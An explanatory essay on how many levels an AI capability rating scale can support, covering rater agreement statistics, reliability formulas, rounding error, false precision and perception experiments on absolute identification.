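# How many levels an AI capability scale can support: rater agreement, resolution and false precision

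## What a capability scale measures and what can go wrong with its levels

A capability scale is a set of ordered levels for rating how well an AI system, or a piece of its work, does something. Some scales have three or five levels with a written description of each, and others run from 0 to 100 with descriptions only at the ends. Researchers use them to compare systems, and some developers tie safety measures to the level a model reaches. Usually a rater reads the work and judges which level fits. The rater may be a person or an automated grader, which is a language model that scores outputs against written instructions. Two raters often pick different levels for the same work, and one rater may pick differently on another day. The number of levels a scale can support depends on how large those differences are compared with the distance between adjacent levels.

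### One report on three scales

Suppose an AI system reads fifty documents about flooding in a town and writes a two-page report for the council. A rater gives the report a 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, a 7 on a scale of 1 to 10, and a 72 on a scale of 0 to 100. The three scales have 5, 10 and 101 response options, which are the points a rater can choose from.

The three scores look different but may reflect the same opinion. When each scale is converted to run from 0 to 1, the scores fall at 0.75, 0.67 and 0.72. A grader whose opinion is 0.72 and who picks the nearest available option on each scale would give exactly these scores. Whether real graders do this has to be tested. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, where people and language models scored the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100.

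All three scales in the example are ordinal, meaning that their levels have an order but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the hardness of minerals as the classic case. A harder mineral scratches a softer one, which shows their order but not the size of the gap. The levels of an ordinal scale can therefore be renumbered in any way that keeps their order, but doing so can change how averages compare. Two reports scored 3 and 4 average 3.5, as do two scored 2 and 5. If the top level is renumbered from 5 to 10, the order stays the same, but the second pair now averages 6.

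Strictly, then, ordinal ratings should not be averaged. Stevens conceded that such averages are often useful and saw no good purpose in banning them, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. A 0 to 100 scale has the same weakness, even though its numbers look evenly spaced. Raising a report's score from 20 to 30 need not take the same improvement as raising it from 70 to 80.

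### Scoring an output and placing a system

People use "capability rating" to mean either scoring a single output, such as the flood report, or placing a whole system at a level, such as saying that it writes council reports at level 4.

The second act takes more decisions. Someone has to choose the tasks, decide how many attempts the system gets at each, and adopt a rule for turning many scores into one level. Suppose the system writes twenty reports, and a grader gives twelve of them a 4 and eight of them a 2. The median score is 4, and the average is 3.2, which rounds to 3. If a level means "never does worse than this", the system is at 2. The system therefore has three defensible levels, even though the grader made no mistakes.

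The choice of tasks adds another source of error. A different twenty tasks might have been harder or easier, and rereading the first twenty reports, however carefully, would not reveal this. Good agreement about single outputs is therefore necessary for a trustworthy system-level rating based on them, but far from sufficient.

### Reliability and agreement

Measurement theory treats each score as a true score plus an error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things scored:

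reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Reliability ranges from 0, where the scores are all error, to 1, where they contain no error. Researchers can't observe true scores, so they estimate reliability by repeating the measurement. When different raters score the same items, the estimate is called inter-rater reliability.

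*Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments* (Tinsley and Weiss, 1975) distinguishes agreement from reliability. Raters agree when they give an item the same score. They can be reliable without agreeing if each item's standing relative to the others is the same for every rater.

The table below illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Three graders score ten flood reports on the 1 to 5 scale, and we compare two pairs of graders, A with B and A with C.

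| Report | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Grader B always scores one level above A, so the two rank the reports in the same order but never give the same level. A consistent tendency to score lower than other graders, as A does relative to B, is called severity. Grader C differs from A inconsistently, scoring three reports one level higher and one report one level lower.

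Exact agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same level. It is 0 out of 10 for A and B, and 6 out of 10 for A and C. Adjacent agreement also counts scores one level apart. It is 10 out of 10 for both pairs, so it does not distinguish a constant disagreement from an occasional one. *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability* (Stemler, 2004) points out that adjacent agreement is also inflated on short scales, because on a scale of 1 to 4 most pairs of levels are identical or adjacent.

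Some matches happen by luck, and kappa corrects for them. If p is the observed share of exact matches and e the share expected by chance, then

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

The chance figure comes from how often each grader uses each level. Grader A rates 20% of reports at level 1 and C rates 10% there, so by chance they would both choose level 1 for 2% of reports. The same multiplication gives 9%, 12% and 4% for levels 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 27%. Kappa for A and C is therefore (0.60 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or 0.45. For A and B, chance would produce 21% matches but they had none, so kappa is −0.27.

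Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a 1 against a 2 counts as heavily as a 1 against a 5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version with partial credit for near misses. In its simplest form the penalty is the number of levels between the two scores:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average gap observed / average gap expected by chance)

A and B are always 1 level apart, compared with an average of 1.40 expected by chance, and their weighted kappa is 0.29. A and C are 0.40 levels apart on average, compared with 1.08 expected by chance, and their weighted kappa is 0.63. Other penalties, such as the square of the gap, give different values for the same scores, so a weighted kappa means little without its weights.

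The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, wherever that line lies. It is higher for A and B (a perfect 1.00), who never agree, than for A and C (0.81).

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is a reliability coefficient for numeric ratings, and it can count a constant shift as error or ignore it. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each score as a sum of four parts: the overall average, the item's own departure from that average, the rater's bias, and noise. Each part except the overall average has a variance, and two versions of the ICC follow:

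consistency ICC = item variance / (item variance + noise variance)

absolute-agreement ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + noise variance)

A's and B's scores differ by the same amount on every report, so there is no noise. The ten report averages (1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on) have a variance of 1.17. The graders' own averages, 2.5 and 3.5, have a variance of 0.50. The consistency ICC is therefore 1.17 / 1.17, or 1.00, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 1.17 / (1.17 + 0.50), or 0.70.

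For graders A and C, the estimated variance is 0.83 for the reports and 0.20 for noise. The estimated rater variance is zero because noise of that size is enough to explain the small gap between the two graders' averages, 2.5 and 2.7. The consistency and agreement versions of the ICC are therefore both 0.83 / 1.03, or 0.81. Liljequist and colleagues recommend comparing the two versions as a check, because a consistency ICC clearly higher than the agreement ICC means that some rater is biased.

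| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 60% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Kappa | −0.27 | 0.45 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.70 deserves a second look. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, suggest calling values between 0.5 and 0.75 moderate, and here is a moderate value from two graders who did not share a single score. Even the stricter ICC is a ratio of variances, and a shift of one level is modest beside reports that spread over four. It is no estimate of how often raters match. (Ten reports and two graders are also too few for a real study; Koo and Li advise at least thirty varied items and three raters.)

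Which measure matters depends on how the scores are used. If A and B both grade every report and someone ranks the reports by average score, the shift between the graders doesn't affect the ranking. If A grades one company's system and B grades another's, the second system gains a whole level from the choice of grader. The shift also matters when a level triggers an action. If reports at level 4 or above went to the council without further editing, grader A would send two of the ten and grader B would send five. Stemler notes that a steady difference in severity can be corrected by adding a constant to the harsher rater's scores, but this works only after both raters have scored the same items and someone has measured the gap.

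The ICC also depends on how varied the items are. In another invented table, Tinsley and Weiss had three judges give nearly everyone a 4 or a 5. The judges seldom differed by much, but reliability was low because there was almost no real variation to detect. A low ICC can therefore result from poor graders or from similar reports. The coefficient also depends on whether it describes one rater or the average of several. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, treats this choice as a separate step. Averaging A and C halves the noise variance and raises their ICC from 0.81 to 0.89, but the higher figure overstates the reliability of either grader working alone.

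### Validity and false precision

Validity is whether scores reflect the property they are said to measure. No agreement coefficient can establish it. If two graders both give longer reports higher marks without noticing, their scores may match perfectly, with a kappa and an ICC of 1, but mostly reflect length. The problem is worse with automated graders, since two copies of one language model can share every bias. But low reliability does limit validity, because scores that are mostly error cannot follow any property closely.

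False precision is reporting a score more finely than its error justifies. Suppose the grader who gave the flood report a 72 scored it many times, with no memory of the earlier readings, and the scores had a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of 8 points. The difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a 3-point gap would be very weak evidence that a report scored 75 is better than one scored 72.

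More digits do not by themselves make a score falsely precise. An average over several hundred reports may support a decimal place even though no single score does. A 72 published with a margin of error is less misleading than a "level 4" published without one when another reading of the same report might well have put it at level 3.

### Levels raters can tell apart and options on the form

Asking how many levels a scale should have combines two questions: how many levels raters can tell apart, and how many response options to put on the form.

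The first is about measurement error. The resolution of a scale is the smallest difference in the thing measured that graders can reliably detect with it. If a grader can reliably separate two reports only when they lie about 20 points apart on the 0 to 100 scale, that scale has about five distinguishable levels, even though the form offers 101 numbers. The number of distinguishable levels depends on the graders, their instructions and the range of reports. Better training or averaging several graders' scores could raise it.

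The second question is about design, and its answer may be a different number. A form with exactly five options adds rounding error, because a grader who thinks a report falls midway between 3 and 4 has to pick one. Extra options avoid this. They also preserve small differences that one grader cannot detect but that might show up in an average over many graders. However, graders may use the extra options differently. One may use only multiples of ten while another never goes below 60, and these differences add new error.

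A scale's range doesn't always show how many options raters have. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on all their scales, so a rater using the 0 to 5 scale could write 3.7 and had far more than six options. The published scale can also have a different number of levels from the one raters used. For example, an organisation might collect scores from 0 to 100, average them over several graders, and publish the result in five bands.

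## What measurement theory says about error and the number of levels

The model of a grader's impression as true score plus random error can also show how many levels a scale supports. Give the true scores a standard deviation of 1, so that the spread between reports is the unit of distance, and call the standard deviation of the error s. The reliability of one grader's scores is then

R = 1 / (1 + s²)

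If s is 0.5, R is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8. If a 0 to 100 scale covers four standard deviations of true scores, one standard deviation is 25 points, and with s at 0.5 the grader's typical error is 12.5 points. The grader whose repeated scores for the flood report varied by 8 points would have an s of 0.32 and a reliability of 0.91 if that variation were the only error.

*Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) gives two other, equivalent definitions of reliability. It is the squared correlation between observed and true scores, and it is also the correlation between two parallel sets of scores, which share the same true scores and have uncorrelated errors of equal variance. At R = 0.8, two graders' parallel scores correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.89 with the true scores.

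A reliability of 0.8 is a generous assumption for one person reading a report once. Lee (2026), in *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*, computed reliability in the same way for 889 public datasets of answers to tests and questionnaires. Reliability fell below 0.8 in 30% of the datasets under a lenient definition, which applies to scores that a statistical model has pulled towards the average to reduce noise. Under a strict definition, without that adjustment, it fell below 0.8 in 52% of the datasets and below 0.5 in about one in nine. These tests and questionnaires usually combine many questions, with a median of 16 among the smaller datasets, which made up most of the collection.

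### Putting neighbouring levels in the right order

Spread K levels evenly over the range from two standard deviations below the average to two above, which holds about 95% of the reports. The step between levels is w = 4/K. Now suppose that one grader scores two reports whose true scores are exactly one step apart. The gap between the grader's two impressions averages w, but each impression has its own error, so the gap has a standard deviation of s√2. The chance that the better report gets the higher impression is

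P = Φ(w / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. With five levels, w is 0.8 and P is Φ(0.8 / 0.71), or 87%. Guessing would give 50%.

| Levels | Step (w) | One grader | Average of four graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 97% | over 99% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 87% | 99% |
| 7 | 0.57 | 79% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 71% | 87% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 61% | 71% |
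| 100 | 0.04 | 52% | 55% |

Accuracy falls smoothly as levels are added, so the model has no natural maximum number of levels, and someone has to decide how often a one-step difference should be right. A single grader supports five levels if the standard is 85% and ten if it is 70%.

On the 100-level scale, a one-point difference is almost no evidence of which report is better. A 20-point difference is as informative as one step on the five-level scale, because it is the same distance. The 100-level scores therefore still contain some information, and the false precision comes from treating small gaps as meaningful.

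The percentages also depend on how widely the reports' true scores spread. If the spread halves and the grader's error stays the same, R falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Five levels fitted into this narrower range would be half as far apart, and the grader would correctly order two reports from adjacent levels 71% of the time. A scale that works on a mixture of weak and strong AI systems may therefore fail to separate the leading ones. The formula also assumes that the same grader scores both reports, so that any constant severity cancels out.

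### What averaging several graders can and can't fix

Averaging n graders with independent errors divides the standard deviation of the error by √n. Four graders halve it, from 0.5 to 0.25, and raise the reliability of the score from 0.8 to 0.94. The scale can support twice as many levels at any given accuracy, which is why the last column of the table has 87% at ten levels.

Averaging independent grades reduces random error only by the square root of the number of graders, so finer scales need many more graders. If the number of levels triples, an organisation needs nine graders to order neighbouring levels as accurately as one grader did before. To order neighbours on a 100-level scale as accurately as one grader does on a five-level scale, it would need 400 independent graders for every report.

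Treating the graders' errors as independent is also a strong assumption. Suppose that half of the error variance comes from a bias that all the graders share, such as a preference for long reports. Averaging their scores shrinks only the other half. At 87% accuracy, four graders would then support about 6 levels instead of 10, and no number of graders could support more than about 7.

In this example, the shared bias also raises the correlation between graders to 0.9, although each grader's squared correlation with true quality is still 0.8. An analyst who assumed the errors were independent would calculate a reliability of 0.97 for the average of four graders, but that average's squared correlation with true quality is 0.86.

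Winsteps' *Reliability*, part of the manual for the rating-analysis program Facets, also warns that the program overestimates reliability when raters behave like "scoring machines", because it treats them as independent experts. The manual compares this to running the same multiple-choice answer sheets through a scanner twice and claiming that the test is now more reliable.

### Formulas that turn reliability into a number of levels

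Some researchers prefer to calculate the number of levels directly from R. The best-known formula comes from Rasch measurement, a branch of test theory that places people and test questions on a common line. It starts from the separation index G, the standard deviation of the true scores divided by that of the error:

G = √(R / (1 − R))

strata = (4G + 1) / 3

Strata are levels far enough apart to count as statistically distinct. The formula for the number of strata comes from *Rating Scale Analysis* (1982) by Benjamin Wright and Geoffrey Masters, and Fisher's *Reliability, Separation, Strata Statistics* (1992) explains the derivation. The useful range of scores is about four true standard deviations, plus one error because observed scores spread a little further than true ones. Dividing that range by three errors, the distance required between levels, gives the number of strata.

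The three comes from a significance test. A difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 errors, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, errors to each side. *Number of Person or Item Strata* (Wright and Masters, 2002) describes three as a convenient figure just above this. Two reports three errors apart would be ranked correctly 98% of the time, so the formula sets a much higher standard than the five-level scale met. With R = 0.8, G is 2 and there are three strata, centred 1.5 standard deviations apart.

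G can itself serve as a count of levels, and it is more conservative than the strata count. *Number of Person or Item Strata* recommends G when the extreme scores look like accidents of measurement, and strata when they look like really extreme performances. For a set of AI systems, the choice depends on whether the best few are truly exceptional or scored high by chance, which the reliability coefficient alone cannot show.

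Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages through noise, leads to a third count. If true scores and errors are both normally distributed, one rating carries ½ log₂(1 / (1 − R)) bits of information about the true score. A choice among N equally likely alternatives, made without error, carries log₂ N bits. Setting the two equal gives

N = 1 / √(1 − R)

At R = 0.8 a rating carries 1.16 bits, as much as an error-free choice among 2.2 alternatives. Psychologists have estimated the same kind of quantity from people's judgments of tones and other stimuli.

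The formula doesn't require a fixed range, even spacing or a significance test. But it measures an amount of information, which may not correspond to clean categories. A grader with R = 0.8 would make mistakes even when sorting reports into two groups, because some reports would always lie near the boundary. An engineer can send nearly error-free messages through a noisy channel by encoding each one across many signals, but a grader who gives a report one score can't do this.

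| Reliability (R) | Separation (G) | Strata | Information count | Levels at 90% correct order | Levels at 75% correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.70 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 12.6 |
| 0.95 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

The last two columns use the ordering formula above. For R = 0.8, the counts range from 2 to 8, and each is correct for its own standard. A claim that a scale "supports five levels" is therefore incomplete unless it states the standard. The formulas differ much less in how the count grows with reliability. Raising reliability from 0.8 to 0.95 roughly doubles the count in every column, and requires cutting the error variance by almost four fifths.

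### What rounding costs

To decide how many response options to put on the form, a designer needs to know what is lost when a grader has to round an impression to the nearest option, which none of these counts measures.

If the options are w apart, the rounding error can be anything from −w/2 to w/2. When all values in that interval are about equally likely, its variance is w²/12. Adding it to the variance of the grader's own error gives the reliability of the rounded score:

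R = 1 / (1 + s² + w²/12)

With five options and s = 0.5, the rounding variance is 0.8² / 12, or 0.053, compared with 0.25 for the grader's error. Rounding lowers reliability from 0.80 to 0.77 with five options and to 0.79 with ten. With 100 options the loss is too small to notice, so replacing a five-option form with a 100-option form raises reliability by about 0.03.

This formula makes the coarse form look slightly better than it is, because it ignores the limits at the ends of the scale. A grader with an extremely good impression of a report can only give it the top level. When impressions beyond the range go into the end levels, the squared correlation with the true score is 0.73 for five options, 0.77 for ten and 0.79 for 100. Most of the gain still comes from the first few extra options.

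In this model, neighbouring points on a 100-point scale are almost indistinguishable, yet the 100-point form is the most reliable because coarser forms add rounding error to the grader's own error. If a grader writes 72 when the true score is 65, a coarser form would not have prevented the 7-point error and would have added rounding error to it. Options beyond ten or so improve reliability very little, but they do not reduce it.

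Extra levels become more valuable as graders get more consistent. If s were 0.1, reliability would be 0.99 before rounding and 0.94 after rounding to five options, so rounding would cause most of the error. Averaging across graders might not fix this. Suppose two reports differ slightly but both lie well inside level 4. Very consistent graders would all give both reports a 4, so even the average of a hundred grades would be 4 for each. Noisier graders would sometimes choose 3 or 5, and would choose 5 more often for the better report, so the average would gradually reveal the difference as more graders were added.

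### If more options make graders less accurate

The conclusion that extra options are harmless depends on s staying the same when the form changes. Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated what happens when it does and when it doesn't. (A Likert scale offers a few labelled degrees of agreement, and a visual analog scale is a line or slider that usually records a number from 0 to 100.)

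Their simulations used the model described above. Respondents' true scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each impression was the true score plus a normally distributed error. Evenly spaced thresholds between −2 and 2 converted the impression into an answer. The first set of simulations varied the number of options from 2 to 100 and the standard deviation of the error across ten values from 0.1 to 1.0. The simulated questionnaires had one or three questions and 100, 500 or 1,000 respondents. The main outcome was the rank correlation between answers and true scores.

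With fixed error, the correlation rose most steeply up to about 4 to 6 options and levelled off somewhere between 5 and 10, after which more options had no effect. Averaging the answers to three questions improved the correlation, especially when the error was large, while the number of respondents made little difference. We would expect this from the rounding formula.

In the second set, Sun and colleagues varied the number of options only from 2 to 20 and made the error grow in proportion to that number. They tried three rates of growth.

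| Growth of error | Error with 2 options | Error with 20 options | Best number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Medium | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Large | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |

These optima follow almost entirely from the assumed growth in error. If the error has a standard deviation of cK for K options, its variance is c²K², while the rounding variance is (4/K)² / 12. Their sum is smallest when K is about 1.07 / √c. For the three rates, c = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, the formula gives 6.8, 4.8 and 3.4. If the error grew at a tenth of the lowest rate, the best number of options would be about 21. Sun and colleagues caution that their optima depend heavily on the design of the simulation.

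The simulation shows that if error keeps growing with the number of options, a finer scale is worse beyond some number. Sun and colleagues think error does grow this way in practice and doubt that it can stay constant, though they accept that experiments could settle the question. They suggest that long lists of options may overload or tire people. They also mention that respondents to 0 to 100 scales often use only multiples of ten.

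The last point is weaker than it looks. A grader who uses only multiples of ten still has eleven options, and by the rounding formula this lowers reliability by less than 0.01. Overload could lower it more, but making error strictly proportional to the number of options is an odd way to model overload. It implies that a person given two options forms an almost perfect impression, with an error of 0.05 in the mildest condition, and that this error is ten times larger with twenty options. Much of a grader's error probably comes from misreading the report or weighing its merits oddly, and offering fewer options would not remove that. The warning against 0 to 100 scales is also an extrapolation, since the growing-error simulations stopped at 20 options.

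Evidence from real questionnaires is mixed. Colvin and Gorgun (2020), in *Collapsing Scale Categories*, found that a self-esteem questionnaire related more strongly to outside measures with four options than with six or eight. Sun and colleagues, however, cite an experiment on momentary moods in which sliders did better than seven-point scales.

### Agreement coefficients change with the number of levels

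Most agreement coefficients change with the number of levels on a scale, even when the graders' impressions stay the same. Comparing agreement on a coarser and a finer scale can therefore badly mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the finer scale has made the graders worse.

The table below applies the model to two graders with s = 0.5 and no difference in severity. The rows differ only in the number of levels to which the graders round their impressions. Impressions outside the range go into the nearest end level.

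| Levels | Exact agreement | Kappa | Weighted kappa, linear | Weighted kappa, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Exact agreement falls sharply as levels are added because a finer scale has more boundaries, so two similar impressions are more likely to have one between them. Unweighted kappa also falls, even though it corrects for the drop in chance agreement, because it treats ratings of 71 and 72 as a complete disagreement.

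Linear weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements by the number of levels between two scores, hardly changes as levels are added. Doubling the number of levels roughly doubles both the average gap between the graders' scores and the gap expected by chance, so their ratio stays about the same. Quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements by the square of the gap, rises slightly. When the graders are equally severe, it equals the ordinary correlation between their scores, which rises as rounding error shrinks. The intraclass correlation behaves in much the same way.

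In *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, Brenner and Kliebsch (1996) showed that quadratic weighted kappa for medical ratings should rise with the number of categories under a broad range of conditions, and that linear weighted kappa appears less sensitive to that number. They concluded that readers should consider both the number of categories and the weights when interpreting a coefficient.

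Researchers who reported only exact agreement would therefore conclude that the five-level scale was far better than the 100-level one. If they used quadratic weights, they would find the 100-level scale slightly better. The change from 0.75 to 0.79 comes from removing rounding error, not from more careful grading.

A fairer comparison puts both sets of scores on the same levels. In the model, if the two graders use 100 levels and a researcher merges their scores into five equal bands, they agree exactly 48% of the time, the same as graders who used five levels from the start. If real graders' merged scores agreed clearly less often than scores given directly on five levels, that would be evidence that the finer scale had made their judgments worse.

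## What perception experiments show about telling levels apart

The calculations above took the size of a grader's error as given. Psychologists have measured that error for much simpler judgments, such as how loud a tone is or how long a line looks. A numbered set of tones has a correct answer for each tone, which a flood report lacks, so experimenters can count mistakes exactly. The number of levels people can tell apart turns out to depend heavily on whether they compare two stimuli directly or judge one alone. (A stimulus is whatever the experimenter presents, such as a tone, a line or a taste.)

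### Comparing two lines and naming one

The discrimination threshold is the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person can detect when comparing them directly. Detection becomes less reliable as the difference shrinks, so researchers define the threshold by a chosen success rate, often 75% correct. Weber's law states that the threshold is a roughly constant fraction of the stimulus. *Multidimensional Scaling Methods for Absolute Identification Data* (Dodds, Donkin and colleagues, 2010) cites earlier work that puts this fraction at about 2% for length. Someone who can just tell a 100 mm line from a 102 mm line would therefore need a difference of about 4 mm at 200 mm.

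Dodds and colleagues used sixteen lines, from 15 to 298 pixels long. At 2% a step, about 150 just-detectable steps lie between the shortest and the longest. A scale of line length over this range could have about 150 levels if detection thresholds determined the number.

Absolute identification is a harder task. The experimenter numbers the stimuli from smallest to largest, shows them with their numbers, and then presents them one at a time in random order. The participant must give each one's number without another stimulus to compare it with, and usually learns the correct answer afterwards. A grader who reads one report and picks a level is doing a similar task, but never learns the correct answer.

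Neighbouring lines in the set of sixteen differ in length by 22%. If people detect a 2% difference 75% of the time, that gap is about ten times the detection threshold, and the error in a single look at a line is also about 2%. Someone with no other source of error would misname only one or two lines in a million. In the classic experiments, however, people did only as well as someone who could name six to eight lengths without error.

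According to Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, people's numerical estimates of stimuli are around a hundred times as variable as their direct comparisons of the same stimuli. Identifying stimuli and comparing them also seem to draw on partly different abilities. Murphy, Schneider and Bailey (2010) tested younger and older adults on eight tones of different durations. The two groups were essentially equal at comparing neighbouring tones, but the older adults were better at identifying them.

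The error s in the earlier model can therefore vary for the same grader, depending on how they read the reports. A grader may see immediately that one of two reports is better when reading them side by side, but be unable to reliably assign them different levels when reading them a week apart.

### The experiments behind "seven plus or minus two"

Experimenters usually score absolute identification in bits, the same unit used to count levels by information. A score of b bits corresponds to 2^b equally likely categories. Suppose a listener hears one of eight equally likely tones, which takes 3 bits to specify. The listener always picks the right pair of neighbours (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) but guesses within the pair. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the answer conveys 3 − 1 = 2 bits, as much as identifying four tones perfectly.

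In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed the existing experiments of this kind. In one, Pollack had asked listeners to identify tones by pitch, using sets of 2 to 14 tones. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. The information in their answers rose with the number of tones and then levelled off at 2.5 bits, equivalent to about six categories. With fourteen tones, an answer narrowed the possibilities to two or three on average.

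Garner's experiments on loudness used 4 to 20 intensities between 15 and 110 decibels. Beebe-Center, Rogers and O'Connell had people taste 3 to 17 concentrations of salt, and Hake and Garner asked people to judge where a pointer stood between two marks.

| Attribute | Most stimuli in a set | Limit in bits | Equivalent categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 14 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Loudness | 20 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
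| Saltiness | 17 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Position between two marks | 50 | 3.25 | 9.5 |

Miller added results for other attributes, including hue, brightness, the size of squares and vibration on the chest. The average limit was 2.6 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The lowest was 1.6 bits, for one way of varying the curvature of a line, and the highest was 3.9 bits, for position when people had longer to look. Miller converted the range to 3 to 15 categories and the average to about 6.5, although 2^2.6 is closer to 6.1.

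Stewart and colleagues list slightly lower limits for some of the same experiments, such as 2.3 bits for pitch and 1.7 bits for saltiness. Their collection, which includes later work, also has a wider range, from 1.5 bits (about 3 categories) for the strength of a smell to 4.5 bits (about 23 categories) for the angle of a line.

Like the consistency ICC, a measure in bits is unaffected by rater severity, so a listener who labeled every tone one number too high would still convey full information.

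### Free choice of 101 numbers

Hake and Garner's experiment is also relevant to how many response options to offer. In one version, people could describe the pointer's position with any number from 0 to 100, although it appeared at only 5, 10, 20 or 50 positions. In the other, they could answer only with the positions in use. Their answers contained nearly the same amount of information in both versions, levelling off at 3.25 bits.

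People who could tell apart the equivalent of about ten positions therefore did neither better nor worse with 101 numbers than with a list of five or ten. This result fits the earlier model with a fixed error, in which options beyond about ten make almost no difference. It counts against Sun and colleagues' assumption that error grows in proportion to the number of options. But a 0 to 100 scale suits a pointer between two marks unusually well, because people can see both ends and that the midpoint is 50, whereas they can't see the midpoint of report quality.

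### Why spreading the stimuli out hardly helps

In experiments with tones, spacing the stimuli further apart did little to raise the low limits. When Pollack changed the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20, the information transmitted changed by only a few percent. Stewart and colleagues describe a later experiment in which one set of tones ran from 420 to 563 Hz and another from 363 to 652 Hz. Listeners made almost the same pattern of mistakes with both.

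Laming (2023), in *Autocorrelation in category judgement*, gives a formula for this effect, fitted to an older experiment by Braida and Durlach. Three listeners identified ten tones of different loudness, and the spacing between neighbours varied from 0.25 to 6 decibels. The variance of their error, in squared decibels, was about

1.52 + 0.49 × spacing²

The first term is a fixed error that matters when the tones are close together. The second grows with the range that the ten tones cover. Taking square roots gives the typical error:

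| Spacing between tones | Typical error in decibels | Typical error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 dB | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 1 dB | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 dB | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 6 dB | 4.4 | 0.7 |

Spacing the tones further apart helps at first, but then the error grows almost as fast as the spacing and never falls below 0.7 of a step. Ten equally common tones have a variance of 8.25 squared steps, so the reliability approaches 8.25 / (8.25 + 0.49), or 0.94. By the information formula, that is equivalent to 4.2 categories, which matches the limit of about 2 bits that Laming reports.

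The earlier model assumed that a grader's error stays the same when the reports become more alike. With tones, the listener's error shrinks as the range of tones narrows, until the fixed part of the error dominates. Graders' errors may shrink in the same way. A grader who sees only reports from leading AI systems might use the whole scale for them, and so separate them better than the fixed-error model predicts. But a 4 in that batch would then no longer mean the same as a 4 in a batch of mixed quality.

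### Ends of the range and the previous item

Stewart and colleagues review two other regularities in these experiments. People are more accurate with the smallest and largest stimuli than with those in the middle, partly because they can mistake the lowest tone only for a higher one, but a middle tone for either a higher or a lower one. Accuracy also depends on the size of the set. When Lacouture and Marley used only two neighbouring stimuli, people told them apart almost perfectly, but they often confused the same two within a larger set.

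Answers also depend on what came before. People tend to call a tone louder than it is after a loud tone, and softer than it is after a soft one. Their answers shift slightly away from the tones before that. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment that had looked for such order effects without finding strong ones.

They propose that people have no stable memory of what each level sounds like and instead judge each tone by its difference from the previous one. In simplified form, their relative judgment model is

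answer = previous correct number + perceived difference in steps + noise × number of remaining options

Suppose there are ten tones, the previous one was number 4, and the current one is number 8. The listener hears that the current tone is higher, which leaves six options, 5 to 10. If the previous tone had been number 6, only four options would remain and the noise would be smaller. Listeners rarely get the direction wrong, doing so in only 1.2% of answers in one experiment by Stewart and colleagues.

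Order effects arise because people mix the current difference with earlier ones. Suppose the tones are 9, 4 and 8, and the listener adds a tenth of the previous difference to the current one. The previous difference was −5 and the current one is +4, so the listener perceives 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 steps and answers around 7.5 instead of 8. As in the experiments, the answer shifts towards the previous tone, 4, and away from the one before it, 9.

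The noise term explains why the information is limited. Doubling the number of tones leaves about twice as many possible answers, so the noise doubles when measured in steps but remains the same fraction of the whole scale. Dividing the scale more finely therefore adds almost no information. Spacing the tones further apart doesn't help either, because the noise arises after people hear the tone, when they convert a difference into an answer.

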